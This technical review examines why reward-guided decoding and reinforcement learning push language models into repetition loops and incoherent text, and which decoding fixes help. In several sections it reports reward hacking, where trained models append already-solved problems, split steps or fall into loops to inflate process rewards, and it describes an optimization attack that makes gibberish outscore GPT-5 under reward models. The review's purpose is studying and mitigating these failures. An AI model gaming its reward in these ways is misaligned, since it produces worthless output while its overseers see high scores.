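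Zhong and colleagues give an example of why this goes wrong. After "The painting", the positive model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "good" and 0.03 to "of", while the negative model assigns them 0.01 and 0.05. The classifier therefore estimates the probability that the text is positive as 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, if the next word is "good", and 0.03/0.08, or 0.375, if it is "of".

Suppose GPT-2 alone makes "of" 1,000 times as probable as "good". At a weight of 8, the reward multiplies the odds of "good" against "of" by about 1,200, making "good" more probable than "of". The text becomes more positive but ungrammatical.

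The damaged texts took several forms. One negative passage about a movie ended with "wasted" six times in a row. A positive one strung together film titles and praise without looping. Other methods produced word fragments and unrelated names. All of these decoders sampled from up to 200 candidates, so greedy selection didn't cause the damage.

The classifier's formula suggests that the reward may start a run of repeated words without sustaining it. The classifier combines evidence from every token so far. If the earlier tokens already favor positive sentiment by 1,000 to 1, the probability of positive sentiment is 0.9999 if the next token is "good" and 0.998 if it is "of". At a weight of 140, which Zhong and colleagues used in their main sentiment experiment, the reward favors "good" over "of" by about 124 on the log scale at the first token, but by only 0.2 at this later point. GPT-2's tendency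 to copy could then keep the run going. This is an inference from the formula, since Zhong and colleagues didn't switch the reward off partway through a text.

The corrected method narrows the differences between attribute words and other words, but diversity still fell slowly as steering became stronger. The share of distinct bigrams declined from 0.608 at a weight of 10 to 0.551 at a weight of 140. These figures must pool many texts, because the share of distinct single words was about 0.13, which would mean only six or seven different words in a 50-token text. The decline may therefore reflect texts becoming more alike, rather than each text repeating itself more.

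### Variety held up until steering became extreme

Deng and Raffel took a more detailed series of measurements while steering LLaMA-7B away from toxic language. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. In this table, a prompt counts as toxic if at least one continuation was toxic. They measured perplexity with a separate model, GPT-2 XL.

| Reward weight | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams relative to length |
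|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 12.93 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 7.2% | 15.13 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 4.8% | 17.40 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 29.97 | 0.69 |

The weights look large because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and most candidate next tokens probably differ very little in predicted toxicity. Up to a weight of 200, steering removed most of the toxicity with almost no change in variety. At 500, variety fell sharply. The pattern was nearly identical in larger LLaMA models, including the 65-billion-parameter model.

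Sentiment steering reduced variety at much lower weights than toxicity steering did. When Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large towards positive text with 20 candidates per step, the bigram score fell from 0.79 at a weight of 10 to 0.73 at 60. The score stayed at 0.81 up to a weight of 100 in the toxicity experiment, which used the same model and number of candidates. This is probably because sounding positive favors a small set of words, while avoiding toxicity rules out relatively few.

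The number of candidates also affects the score. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.85. Light steering away from toxicity lowered the score to 0.81 with 20 candidates but only to 0.84 with 50, so most of the drop with 20 candidates came from the shorter list rather than the reward.

Strong guidance can also damage text without a reward model. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) guided a diffusion language model by amplifying the prompt's effect on its predictions. In seven tasks, perplexity was lowest with weak guidance and 3.6 to 11.2 times as high at the strongest setting.

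### Loops, incoherence or lower quality?

Perplexity helps distinguish loops from incoherence, because an established loop is very predictable and so has low perplexity. Perplexity more than doubled in the toxicity experiment and rose rapidly during attribute collapse, which suggests that heavy steering did not mainly produce established loops in either case.

The evidence for incoherence is therefore stronger than the evidence for loops. The two can occur together, as in the passage that ended with "wasted", and the first few copies of an odd phrase may still be improbable. In the toxicity experiment, variety fell as perplexity rose, which is consistent with unusual words recurring. But with only 20 tokens, a phrase longer than six tokens could not appear three times.

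The main evidence that reward steering lowers judged quality is the Qwen3 experiment, in which GPT-4 preferred the unsteered answers by a clear margin. The evidence that steering causes loops consists only of scattered examples and indirect measures. Khanov and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Deng and Raffel don't report how often outputs loop at each reward weight.

Testing whether reward steering causes loops wouldn't require an unusually large experiment. If steering doubled the share of looping answers from 5% to 10%, about 435 answers at each steering weight would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Wang and colleagues already generated 1,000 answers per setting. The test would mainly need much longer answers and a direct loop detector.

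## Do reward models score degenerate text too high?

Reward models can score degenerate text far too high, but the clearest cases are texts that researchers found by optimizing against the reward model. The same model may score ordinary repetition, random gibberish and optimized gibberish very differently, so evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

### Ordinary repetition

The obvious test is to replace part of a good answer with copies of one of its own sentences, keeping the length the same, and score it again. No published study appears to have done this with the kind of reward model used to guide decoding.

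Most robustness tests make edits that shouldn't change which answer is better. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed texts in ways that preserve their meaning or ranking, and found that leading reward models' accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. *Reward Auditor* (2025) varied formatting, punctuation and style. Duplicating a sentence is different because it should lower the score.

*PRMBench* (2025) comes closer by testing whether process reward models detect redundant steps and circular logic, in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step. But it counts any unnecessary step as redundant, which covers much more than verbatim copying.

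The closest direct test used BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) appended extra copies of the last four tokens to good human translations.

| Extra copies | BLEURT score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 0.666 |
| 20 | 0.683 |
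| 30 | 0.689 |

BLEURT correctly scored the repetitive versions lower than the originals, but the penalty shrank as the repetition got worse, so a system that had already written ten copies could raise its score by writing twenty more. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, which, unlike BLEURT, have no reference translation to compare with. The length of the text also changed with the repetition.

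### Length bias

Length bias affects any comparison between a loop and a shorter answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes this bias, in which reward models give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. Loops often run to the length limit, so a reward model could score a looping answer highly for its length, even if it penalizes repetition.

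Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for every extra 100 tokens and subtracts 0.8 for heavy repetition. These numbers are invented.

| Answer | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100 tokens | 2.0 |
| Short answer, then a loop | 400 tokens | 2.4 |
| Short answer, then new material | 400 tokens | 3.2 |

The loop scores higher than the short answer, although this model penalizes repetition. Only the comparison between the two 400-token answers reveals the penalty.

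Length bias can favor loops in best-of-N and RLHF because both compare finished responses of different lengths. But in token-by-token steering with a prefix score, all the candidates at a given step produce prefixes with the same number of tokens, so a length bonus can't favor a looping token over one that starts a new sentence. It can't favor continuing over stopping either, because the end-of-text marker is also one token.

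A value function could bring the bias back because it predicts the final reward, and continuing usually leads to a longer response than stopping. If the reward model overrates long answers, an accurate value function will too.

### Metrics based on likelihood favor repetition

He and colleagues also tested metrics that use a language model's probabilities to measure quality, and most of these gave repetitive text better scores. One was perplexity under GPT-2 Large, where lower is better. Another was BARTScore, the average log-probability of a text under BART, a model that rewrites one text as another. The BARTScore figures here measure how probable a summary is given other human-written summaries of the same article.

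| Extra copies of the last four tokens | Perplexity of Wikipedia passages | BARTScore of news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.81 | −2.72 |
| 10 | 15.48 | −2.12 |
| 20 | 10.70 | −1.68 |
| 30 | 8.08 | −1.45 |

A rough calculation suggests that the copies were almost entirely predictable. A 250-token passage with a perplexity of 21.81 has a total surprisal of about 771 in natural-log units. Thirty copies add 120 tokens. If those tokens added no surprisal, the average over all 370 tokens would be 2.08, which corresponds to a perplexity of 8.0, close to the measured 8.08.

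RoBERTa, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, also gave repetitive passages better scores, so the effect isn't limited to models that read from left to right. But scores barely changed with a version of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is given the summary, since the repeated text doesn't make the reference much easier to predict.

These metrics are averages, so adding very predictable tokens improves them, whereas appending a loop to a finished text can never raise a sum of log-probabilities. But when a decoder chooses between two tokens at the same position, the more predictable one scores higher under either a sum or an average.

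### Do autoregressive reward models inherit the problem?

The language models that GenARM and UniARM use as reward models could reinforce loops if they still favor copying after preference training. This is an inference, because He and colleagues tested only models without preference training.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that the word probabilities a model learns in pretraining may still affect its scores when it is used as a reward model. The paper compared the scores that ten reward models gave to individual tokens with how common those words are in English. On a prompt built around the word "best", all ten gave higher scores to more common words, and on one built around "worst", seven did.

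After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the pattern remained in only two of the ten models for "best" but in eight for "worst", so the evidence for leakage is mixed. Word frequency is also not the same as repetition, and these models weren't necessarily autoregressive.

A researcher could test this directly, with little compute, by giving the autoregressive reward model contexts with one, three and ten copies of a sentence. For each context, they would record the model's log-probabilities for the token that continues the loop and for a sensible alternative. If the gap in favor of the loop token grows with the number of copies, the reward reinforces the loop.

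The result would also depend on how the reward is defined. Suppose the looping token has a probability of 0.9 both before and after preference training. A reward equal to the trained model's log-probability strongly favors that token over one with a probability of 0.05. A reward equal to the change in log-probability during training gives the looping token zero, because the model's tendency to copy is the same before and after.

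### Small errors that optimization amplifies

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail when another system optimizes for its score. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with Sudoku puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

Researchers trained a classifier on a million completed grids to estimate the probability that a grid was valid. The data included 500 invalid grids (0.05%) that were labelled valid. These were the only grids in the data that ended in the digit 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers sampled as a check.

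Pang and colleagues then used the classifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model learned to end about 85% of its grids with a 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the 500 errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The mistake was too rare to do much harm in imitation, but reinforcement learning made it common because the classifier rewarded it highly.

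A reward model can also fail on text unlike anything in its training data. In another version of the experiment, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. Reward models may similarly score loops too high if the preference data contains few of them.

Pang and colleagues found such a gap in real translation data. Among 247,157 translations with human ratings of the kind used to train BLEURT, only 58 had more than 40% repeated trigrams. They used a smaller version of BLEURT as the reward for training a German-to-English translation model, then examined how the model translated very long source texts during training.

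Translations with more than 40% repeated trigrams had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%. The reward therefore did not discourage repetition, and both BLEURT scores and repetition rose during training, even with a fairly large KL penalty.

The two averages come from different translations, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition as well as the experiment by He and colleagues does. The results may also differ because He and colleagues added loops to good human translations. A loop may reduce quality less when the rest of the translation is already poor.

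Optimization doesn't always lead to repetition. In one Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues made repeated digits in the last nine cells an almost perfect sign of an invalid grid. The reward model learned to rely on this, and the model trained with it mostly avoided repeats, but 92.8% of its grids without repeats were still invalid. In a Chinese-to-English experiment, human annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors. After training, more than three quarters of the model's translations contained an ellipsis.

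How the trained model exploits the reward therefore depends on the reward's errors. If the reward penalizes repetition too heavily, the model could produce varied nonsense instead of loops.

### Random gibberish scores low, optimized gibberish scores high

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce text that is meaningless to people but scores highly with a chosen reward model. The attack needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

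Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models. They repeated the experiment on a related model built on Qwen3-8B. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight responses of each type with an answer from GPT-5. The two attacks differ in how they turn the trained model's output into gibberish.

| Text | Llama model: average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's | Qwen model: average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's |
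|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimized gibberish, first attack | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, second attack | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The first attack on the Llama model led GPT-5 by an average of 16.16 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size implies about a one-in-ten-million chance that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer.

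The random-token control shows that these reward models don't overrate gibberish in general. The second attack's output before training also supports this. It was already gibberish, but on the Llama model it averaged −18.15 and outscored GPT-5 only about 1% of the time. The high scores come from particular patterns found during training.

Those patterns include a lot of repetition. One response to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. But these responses contain more than repeated text, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues didn't remove or rearrange the repeated fragments to measure their effect, so the high scores may depend on something else in the text.

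The score also depended on having almost the whole response. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut responses from the first attack on the Llama model at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each resulting prefix. The shortest prefixes had negative scores, and every prefix of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. Between 1,792 tokens and the full 2,048, the average score jumped from about +7 to above +30.

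Ordinary length bias doesn't explain this, because it would raise the score gradually. Zhang, Huo and colleagues suggest that the reward model responds to these patterns only when the sequence is long enough. Another possibility is that the score depends on the ending, since cutting a response short also removes its last tokens. Training rewarded only complete responses, so it did not optimize the shorter prefixes to score well.

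### Why steering may never reach such text

The attack used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the trained model close to the text it originally produced. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the steering objective described earlier, which makes the reward weight infinite. Each training step also updated the model's weights using the scores of 512 responses, so a pattern that worked on one prompt could carry over to the next, whereas a steered decoder starts again with every response.

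Exact steering at an ordinary reward weight would almost never produce this gibberish. On the Llama model, the second attack outscored GPT-5 by 26.3 points on average. With w = 1.5, that lead multiplies the odds of the gibberish by about 10¹⁷. But even if the base model gave every token a probability of 0.5 in both the 2,048-token gibberish and a sound 300-token answer, the gibberish would be about 10⁵²⁶ times less probable before the reward is applied, because it is longer. Real gibberish would be far less probable than that.

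Token-by-token steering offers less protection in principle because it adds a weighted reward at every step, so misleading prefix scores could push the text further from the base model than the finished text's reward would justify. A top-k limit still restricts each choice to the k tokens that are most probable under the base model in that context. The truncation results also suggest that prefix scores would do little to steer a decoder toward this particular text, at least for the first 1,792 tokens.

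None of this protects against a clean loop, since the base model itself favors the tokens of an established loop.

### Process reward models and runaway repetition

The most direct evidence that optimizing a reward can produce loops comes from training models to solve math problems. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using two existing types of process reward model. One, which they call PRM, judges whether each step is correct, and the other, PQM, learns to rank the steps. The training included a KL penalty with a small coefficient (0.001).

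With both types, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. Repetition, measured as the share of bigrams or trigrams that were repeats, whichever was higher, approached its maximum of 1. One response about an arithmetic sequence started sensibly but restarted after a mistake. It then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and eventually contained little except "Let" and "Let9".

The reward model may not have rated those repeated lines as good. In this kind of training, the credit for a step includes the summed scores of all later steps. If every score lies between 0 and 1, even a bad step adds to the total. The next table uses invented scores to compare adding step scores with multiplying them.

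| Solution | Sum of scores | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps, each scoring 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| The same, then 45 repeated steps scoring 0.9 | 45 | 0.005 |
| The same, then 45 repeated steps scoring 0.2 | 13.5 | 2 × 10⁻³² |

In the last row, the reward model correctly gives the repeated steps low scores, yet the sum is three times that of the sound solution alone. Adding steps can't raise the product, because every factor is at most 1. Reward exploitation can therefore come from how a training method combines the scores, even when the scores are sensible.

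Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct given that all the earlier steps were, then multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole solution is correct. Models trained with this reward did not fall into loops.

A product has the opposite weakness of favoring short solutions, because one step scoring 0.9 gets a higher product than five such steps. When the researchers replaced the PRM and PQM scores with their logarithms, which turns the sum into the logarithm of a product, the responses became very short. But the arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because responses also became very short when the researchers tried a version of their own reward that added up positive scores, which should have favored extra steps.

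Averaging the step scores creates other loopholes. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the fraction of steps judged correct and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. If three of four steps are correct, the fraction is 0.75. Splitting the three correct steps into twelve smaller ones raises it to 12/13, or 0.92, without improving the solution. The trained models learned to do this. When another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the models put the entire solution into one step.

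Rahman and colleagues also saw models append an unrelated problem they had already solved. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. None of these tricks is a loop, so a model can exploit a process reward without repeating text.

Outside mathematics, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, describes repetition as a classic form of reward hacking. The text degrades into nonsense or loops while the reward stays flat or rises, usually between training steps 50 and 150. It attributes this to rewarding surface features, such as length and keywords, while using a weak KL penalty. This is a practitioner's diagnosis and was not tested in a controlled comparison.

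*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a milder effect. Training Qwen3-4B on scores from a rubric-based judge raised the model's repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while a different reward design lowered it to 7.52. The paper suggests that judges overlook repeated wording, but the second result shows that reinforcement learning can also make text less repetitive.

### The same types of reward model helped beam search

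PRM and PQM did much better when they guided a search without changing the language model. In beam search over reasoning steps, the language model generates N candidates, the reward model selects the best few, and the language model continues from those until the solutions are complete. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Model underlying the reward model | PRM accuracy, N = 4 → 100 | PQM accuracy, N = 4 → 100 |
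|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.8% → 58.0% | 52.7% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.1% → 60.1% | 52.7% → 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% → 39.5% | 39.2% → 41.3% |

More candidates wouldn't raise accuracy if the scores were uninformative. On a second set of problems, accuracy was also higher with 100 candidates than with 4 in all six cases. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from several beam sizes. In several cases, the gains had largely levelled off by 20 candidates.

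More search didn't improve accuracy with every reward model. With the Llama models and an outcome reward model, accuracy fell from 38.1% with 4 candidates to 36.7% with 100. Zhang, Shan and colleagues don't report how repetitive the beam-search solutions were, so the decline may be unrelated to loops.

At least two things could explain the contrast between training and search. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it can make a once-rare loop common, whereas beam search chooses among at most 100 candidates from an unchanged model. Beam search also compares unfinished solutions with the same number of steps, so even summing the scores doesn't reward extra steps until some solutions finish. After that, the experiment's 30-step cap limited any such reward.

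Measuring repetition in a beam search with summed scores and a much higher step limit would help separate these explanations. If loops appeared, the way the scores are combined would be enough to cause them without any change to the model's weights.

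## Which changes to decoding hold up?

Limiting the reward reduces reward exploitation in steered decoders, but the experiments that showed this did not include loop counts. The evidence that penalties on repeated text reduce loops comes from ordinary decoders, without a reward model. No published study appears to have combined the two methods, so any advice for a steered decoder that loops has to draw on separate findings.

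### Capping the reward

Wang and colleagues repeated their Qwen3-8B experiment with a cap on the reward for each token. They tried caps of 5 and 2, and any candidate that scored above the cap was counted as scoring the cap. Both caps lowered the average measured reward, but at the higher weights they raised the share of steered answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered ones. Without a cap, that share had fallen below 40%. With the cap of 2, Wang and colleagues saw no reward exploitation even at the highest weight, which was also 2.

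A cap prevents a candidate from winning on an extreme score. It also removes steering between any two candidates that both exceed it, because their capped scores are equal and the choice depends only on the base model's probabilities. Unsteered Qwen3 answers averaged 2.76 on this reward model, so a cap of 2 probably produced many ties, especially late in an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from steering less.

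Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a bounded reward can move the text. If every token's score lies between 0 and B, and the decoder samples from the steered probabilities for at most T tokens, then

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ w × T × B

At each step, the reward multiplies a token's probability by at most exp(w × B). Rescaling cannot increase that factor, because no score is negative. Over T steps, the logarithms of these factors add up to at most w × T × B.

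The bound is loose. With w = 1.5, B = 2 and T = 128, it allows a divergence of 384. The divergence for best-of-64 can't exceed log 64, or about 4.2, because drawing 64 responses makes any one response at most 64 times as likely to be chosen. The token-level bound also grows with length, so it is weakest for long outputs, where loops are most common. It doesn't strictly apply to the capped experiment, which used greedy selection and left negative scores unclipped.

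A cap on the reward protects against a misleading reward, but it can also stop an accurate one from ending a loop that has already started. Suppose the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.99 and the most likely token that would end it has a probability of 0.005, so the odds of repeating are 198 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and the reward weight w is 1.5, steering can change the log odds by at most 3, which changes the odds by a factor of about 20. Even if the reward model gives the exit token the highest possible score and the looping token the lowest, the odds of repeating are still about 10 to 1, and a greedy decoder repeats every time.

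Clipping only from above is less restrictive. If the looping token scored −4 and the exit token scored 2, the weighted difference would be 9, above the 5.3 needed to leave this loop.

### A different threshold for each prompt

A plain cap discards distinctions between good responses. Wang and colleagues therefore asked which reward between 0 and B would make the steered answers best, judged by the original reward. Raising the score of one response y slightly changes the average original reward at a rate of

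w × q(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − average r under q ]

This is positive for every better-than-average response and negative for every worse one. The best scheme therefore gives B to responses above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold must equal the steered model's resulting average reward.

In the earlier example, two responses have base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 2. With B = 3 and w = 1, the threshold is 1.69. The first response now gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 3, which makes their steered probabilities 0.31 and 0.69. The average original reward is then 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 2 = 1.69, which matches the threshold as required.

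The threshold varies by prompt because the base model answers some prompts better than others. Wang and colleagues estimate it from ten sampled responses, or from the ten candidates at each token when they score prefixes directly. They also replace the reward's jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve, since otherwise a tiny change in score near the threshold could switch the reward between those two values.

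The table compares several versions of the reward on Qwen3-8B with the Reddit prompts. Each cell gives the average original reward, then the diversity score.

| Reward used for steering | Prefix scoring | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.26, 0.82 | 3.10, 0.77 |
| Capped | 3.29, 0.81 | 2.96, 0.82 |
| Smooth threshold at the samples' average reward | 3.30, 0.74 | 3.18, 0.80 |
| Smooth threshold chosen by the rule above | 3.40, 0.81 | 3.37, 0.78 |

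The chosen threshold gave the highest reward with little change in diversity. Setting it to the simple average lowered diversity from 0.82 to 0.74 under prefix scoring, so a bounded reward can still make text more repetitive.

GPT-4 judged the threshold method at least as good as ordinary steering in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the model, prompts and decoder. The gain was less convincing when a different reward model scored the answers. The score rose from 3.20 to 3.40 in one such test, but only from −4.58 to −4.52 in another.

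In a loop, a threshold can enlarge a small difference in reward. Suppose the looping token scores 1 and the exit token scores 3, with the same base probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005. At w = 0.5, the exit token's weighted lead is 1. With B = 10 and the steepness that worked well on the Reddit prompts, the lead grows to about 3.8. That is still short of the 5.3 needed to offset the base probabilities, but it would break a weaker loop. The same effect would help a loop start if the reward model scored the looping token higher.

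Random errors did little damage in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, the average reward under ordinary steering changed from 3.23 to 3.14 on one set of prompts and from 3.26 to 3.31 on the other. Errors that push the same way at every step are probably more harmful.

### Sampling instead of greedy choice

Chen and Wang found that sampling doesn't reliably end loops in practice, even though a sampler can leave a loop when the looping token has the highest score. They asked models for structured outputs such as JSON, tables, logs and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and no reward model. These are the numbers of outputs, out of 360, that looped until the limit.

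| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings, with truncation | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation made it possible to leave a loop at any token, but most of the improvement came from the higher temperature. The higher temperature also reduced the share of requested list items that Llama produced, from 66.1% with the recommended settings to 46.7% at temperature 1. Qwen's share rose from 34.0% to 40.1%.

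Reward-guided samplers that draw from the top k candidates, as the sampling version of *ARGS* does, always keep at least one alternative to the looping token. Adding nucleus truncation after the reward could remove every alternative.

### Choosing among sentences or whole answers

Best-of-N uses the reward model to score only complete responses. Whether it prevents loops depends on how the reward model ranks looping responses. If half of all responses loop and the reward model always ranks them last, best-of-8 returns a loop only when all eight samples loop, which happens 0.4% of the time. If only 1% of responses loop but the reward model always ranks them first, best-of-64 returns a loop 47% of the time.

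Block-wise selection generates several candidates for the next sentence or reasoning step and keeps the best. Suppose the base model has a 95% chance of writing another copy of the current sentence. The chance that at least one candidate avoids the copy is then 34% with eight candidates and 96% with 64. The reward model also compares complete sentences, although the answer is still unfinished. This fits the earlier results on math problems, where searching over reasoning steps usually worked better with more candidates. But if truncation leaves only the token that continues the loop, all the candidates will be identical.

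*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compares token-level steering with selecting whole answers. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a recent Skywork reward model. In the safety test, an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it, and lower figures are better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness.

| Method | Successful attacks | Helpfulness | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) |
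|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| Greedy *ARGS* | 43.1% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Rejection sampling | 47.1% | 8.57 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |

Best-of-64 beat token-level steering on every measure, though only by about one percentage point on the two sets of questions. It also refused 0.4% of harmless requests, compared with 4.0% for token-level steering. For a 128-token answer, best-of-64 generates 8,192 tokens but scores only 64 answers, while *ARGS* with ten candidates generates only 128 tokens but scores 1,280 prefixes. Lin and Zhang's comparison didn't measure repetition, so it supports whole-answer selection only on general quality.

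### Hedging against a flawed reward

Selecting more strongly for reward doesn't always improve the output when the reward model scores some bad responses too highly. In an invented example, 80% of the base model's responses are ordinary (quality 0.5), 19% are good (quality 1) and 1% are loops (quality 0). The reward model correctly ranks good responses above ordinary ones but ranks loops above both.

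| N in best-of-N | Chance of choosing a loop | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 12 | 11% | 0.85 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.53 |

The measured reward rises with each row of the table, but quality peaks at N = 12. Hedging means choosing a selection strength near that peak. To find it, a developer needs to measure real quality on a small set of prompts, using a trusted judge or known correct answers.

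*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes two gentler variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks a response at random with probability proportional to exp(w × reward). For three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and w = 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Best-of-Poisson keeps the highest-reward response but draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which closely approximates exact steering if rewards are uniformly distributed. HedgeTune, an existing method, tunes the strength of such selection.

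Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino extend the idea by adjusting the base model's influence too. Their target distribution is

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^α × exp( w × r(x, y) )

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary steering. A value below 1 works like a higher temperature for the base model alone, leaving the reward at full strength. With several reward or language models, each gets its own weight, and the product of the weighted models is called a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. The method sets the weights by sampling answers to calibration prompts, scoring their real quality and adjusting the weights to raise the average score. A weight can become negative if a reward model tends to give higher scores to worse answers.

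Lowering α could reduce looping because it weakens the base model's preference for predictable text. Suppose a looping response has a log-probability of −60 and a sound one −150. With α = 0.5, the selection rule gives the sound response an advantage of 45 on the log scale before counting any reward. The same rule would give improbable nonsense an even bigger advantage, so α needs calibrating.

The same adjustment could be applied to single tokens. With α = 0.5, the looping token's odds would fall from 198:1 to 14:1, so a capped reward that shifts the odds by a factor of 20 could break the loop. This is an extrapolation from the SLOP experiments, which used the adjustment to choose among finished answers.

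Pooling reward models helps most when they make different mistakes. In a simplified model of yes-or-no questions, the paper's formula implies that if one model is right 84% of the time, four pooled models with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are right only 90% of the time. Pooling reward models that all overrate loops would therefore add little protection against loops.

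Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested calibration on visual multiple-choice questions and grade-school math, and report that it reduced the effect of flawed rewards while preserving performance. The multiple-choice answers were single letters, so they could not have contained a loop.

### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Lin and Zhang propose a method that doesn't change most tokens and intervenes only where the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. At those positions, it uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the reward most, inserts that token and lets the base model continue to the next position above the threshold. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

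One reason to intervene so rarely is that SEA, an earlier method that uses reward gradients to adjust the logits throughout the response, scored 7.34 for helpfulness, below the unsteered model's 8.03. Lin and Zhang also observe that SEA often produces incoherent text. They report that their method was competitive with or better than other approaches and more resistant to reward exploitation.

The entropy trigger would rarely act inside an established loop, where the next token is nearly certain. If the looping token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.08 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for an even choice between two tokens. The method might still redirect the text at an uncertain point before a loop begins.

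### Penalties on repeated words and phrases

Other methods lower the probability of repeated text directly. The standard repetition penalty changes the logit of any token that has already appeared, dividing it by a fixed number if the logit is positive and multiplying it by that number if the logit is negative. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit instead, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier occurrence. N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text.

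The standard penalty is flawed because adding 10 to every logit changes the penalty, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Dividing by 1.1 lowers a logit of 10 by 0.9 and a logit of 20 by 1.8.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend a passage that matches earlier text. If the last M tokens match an earlier run and the candidate is the token that followed it, DRY subtracts

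0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

from the logit, provided M is at least 2. A match of two tokens costs 0.8, one of five costs 4.3 and one of ten costs about 70. By default, matches can't cross newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, which DRY calls sequence breakers. They protect formatting that has to recur, such as speakers' names in a dialogue.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* compares these methods using untruncated sampling at temperature 1. The repetition column gives the share of tokens that extended a match of at least four tokens, averaged over three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The other columns give the accuracy of a compressed Llama-3-70B-Instruct on general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school math (GSM8K).

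| Method | Repetition | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | | |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | | |
| Standard repetition penalty | 8.3% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Blocking repeated 4-grams | 4.3% | 71.4% | 81.2% |

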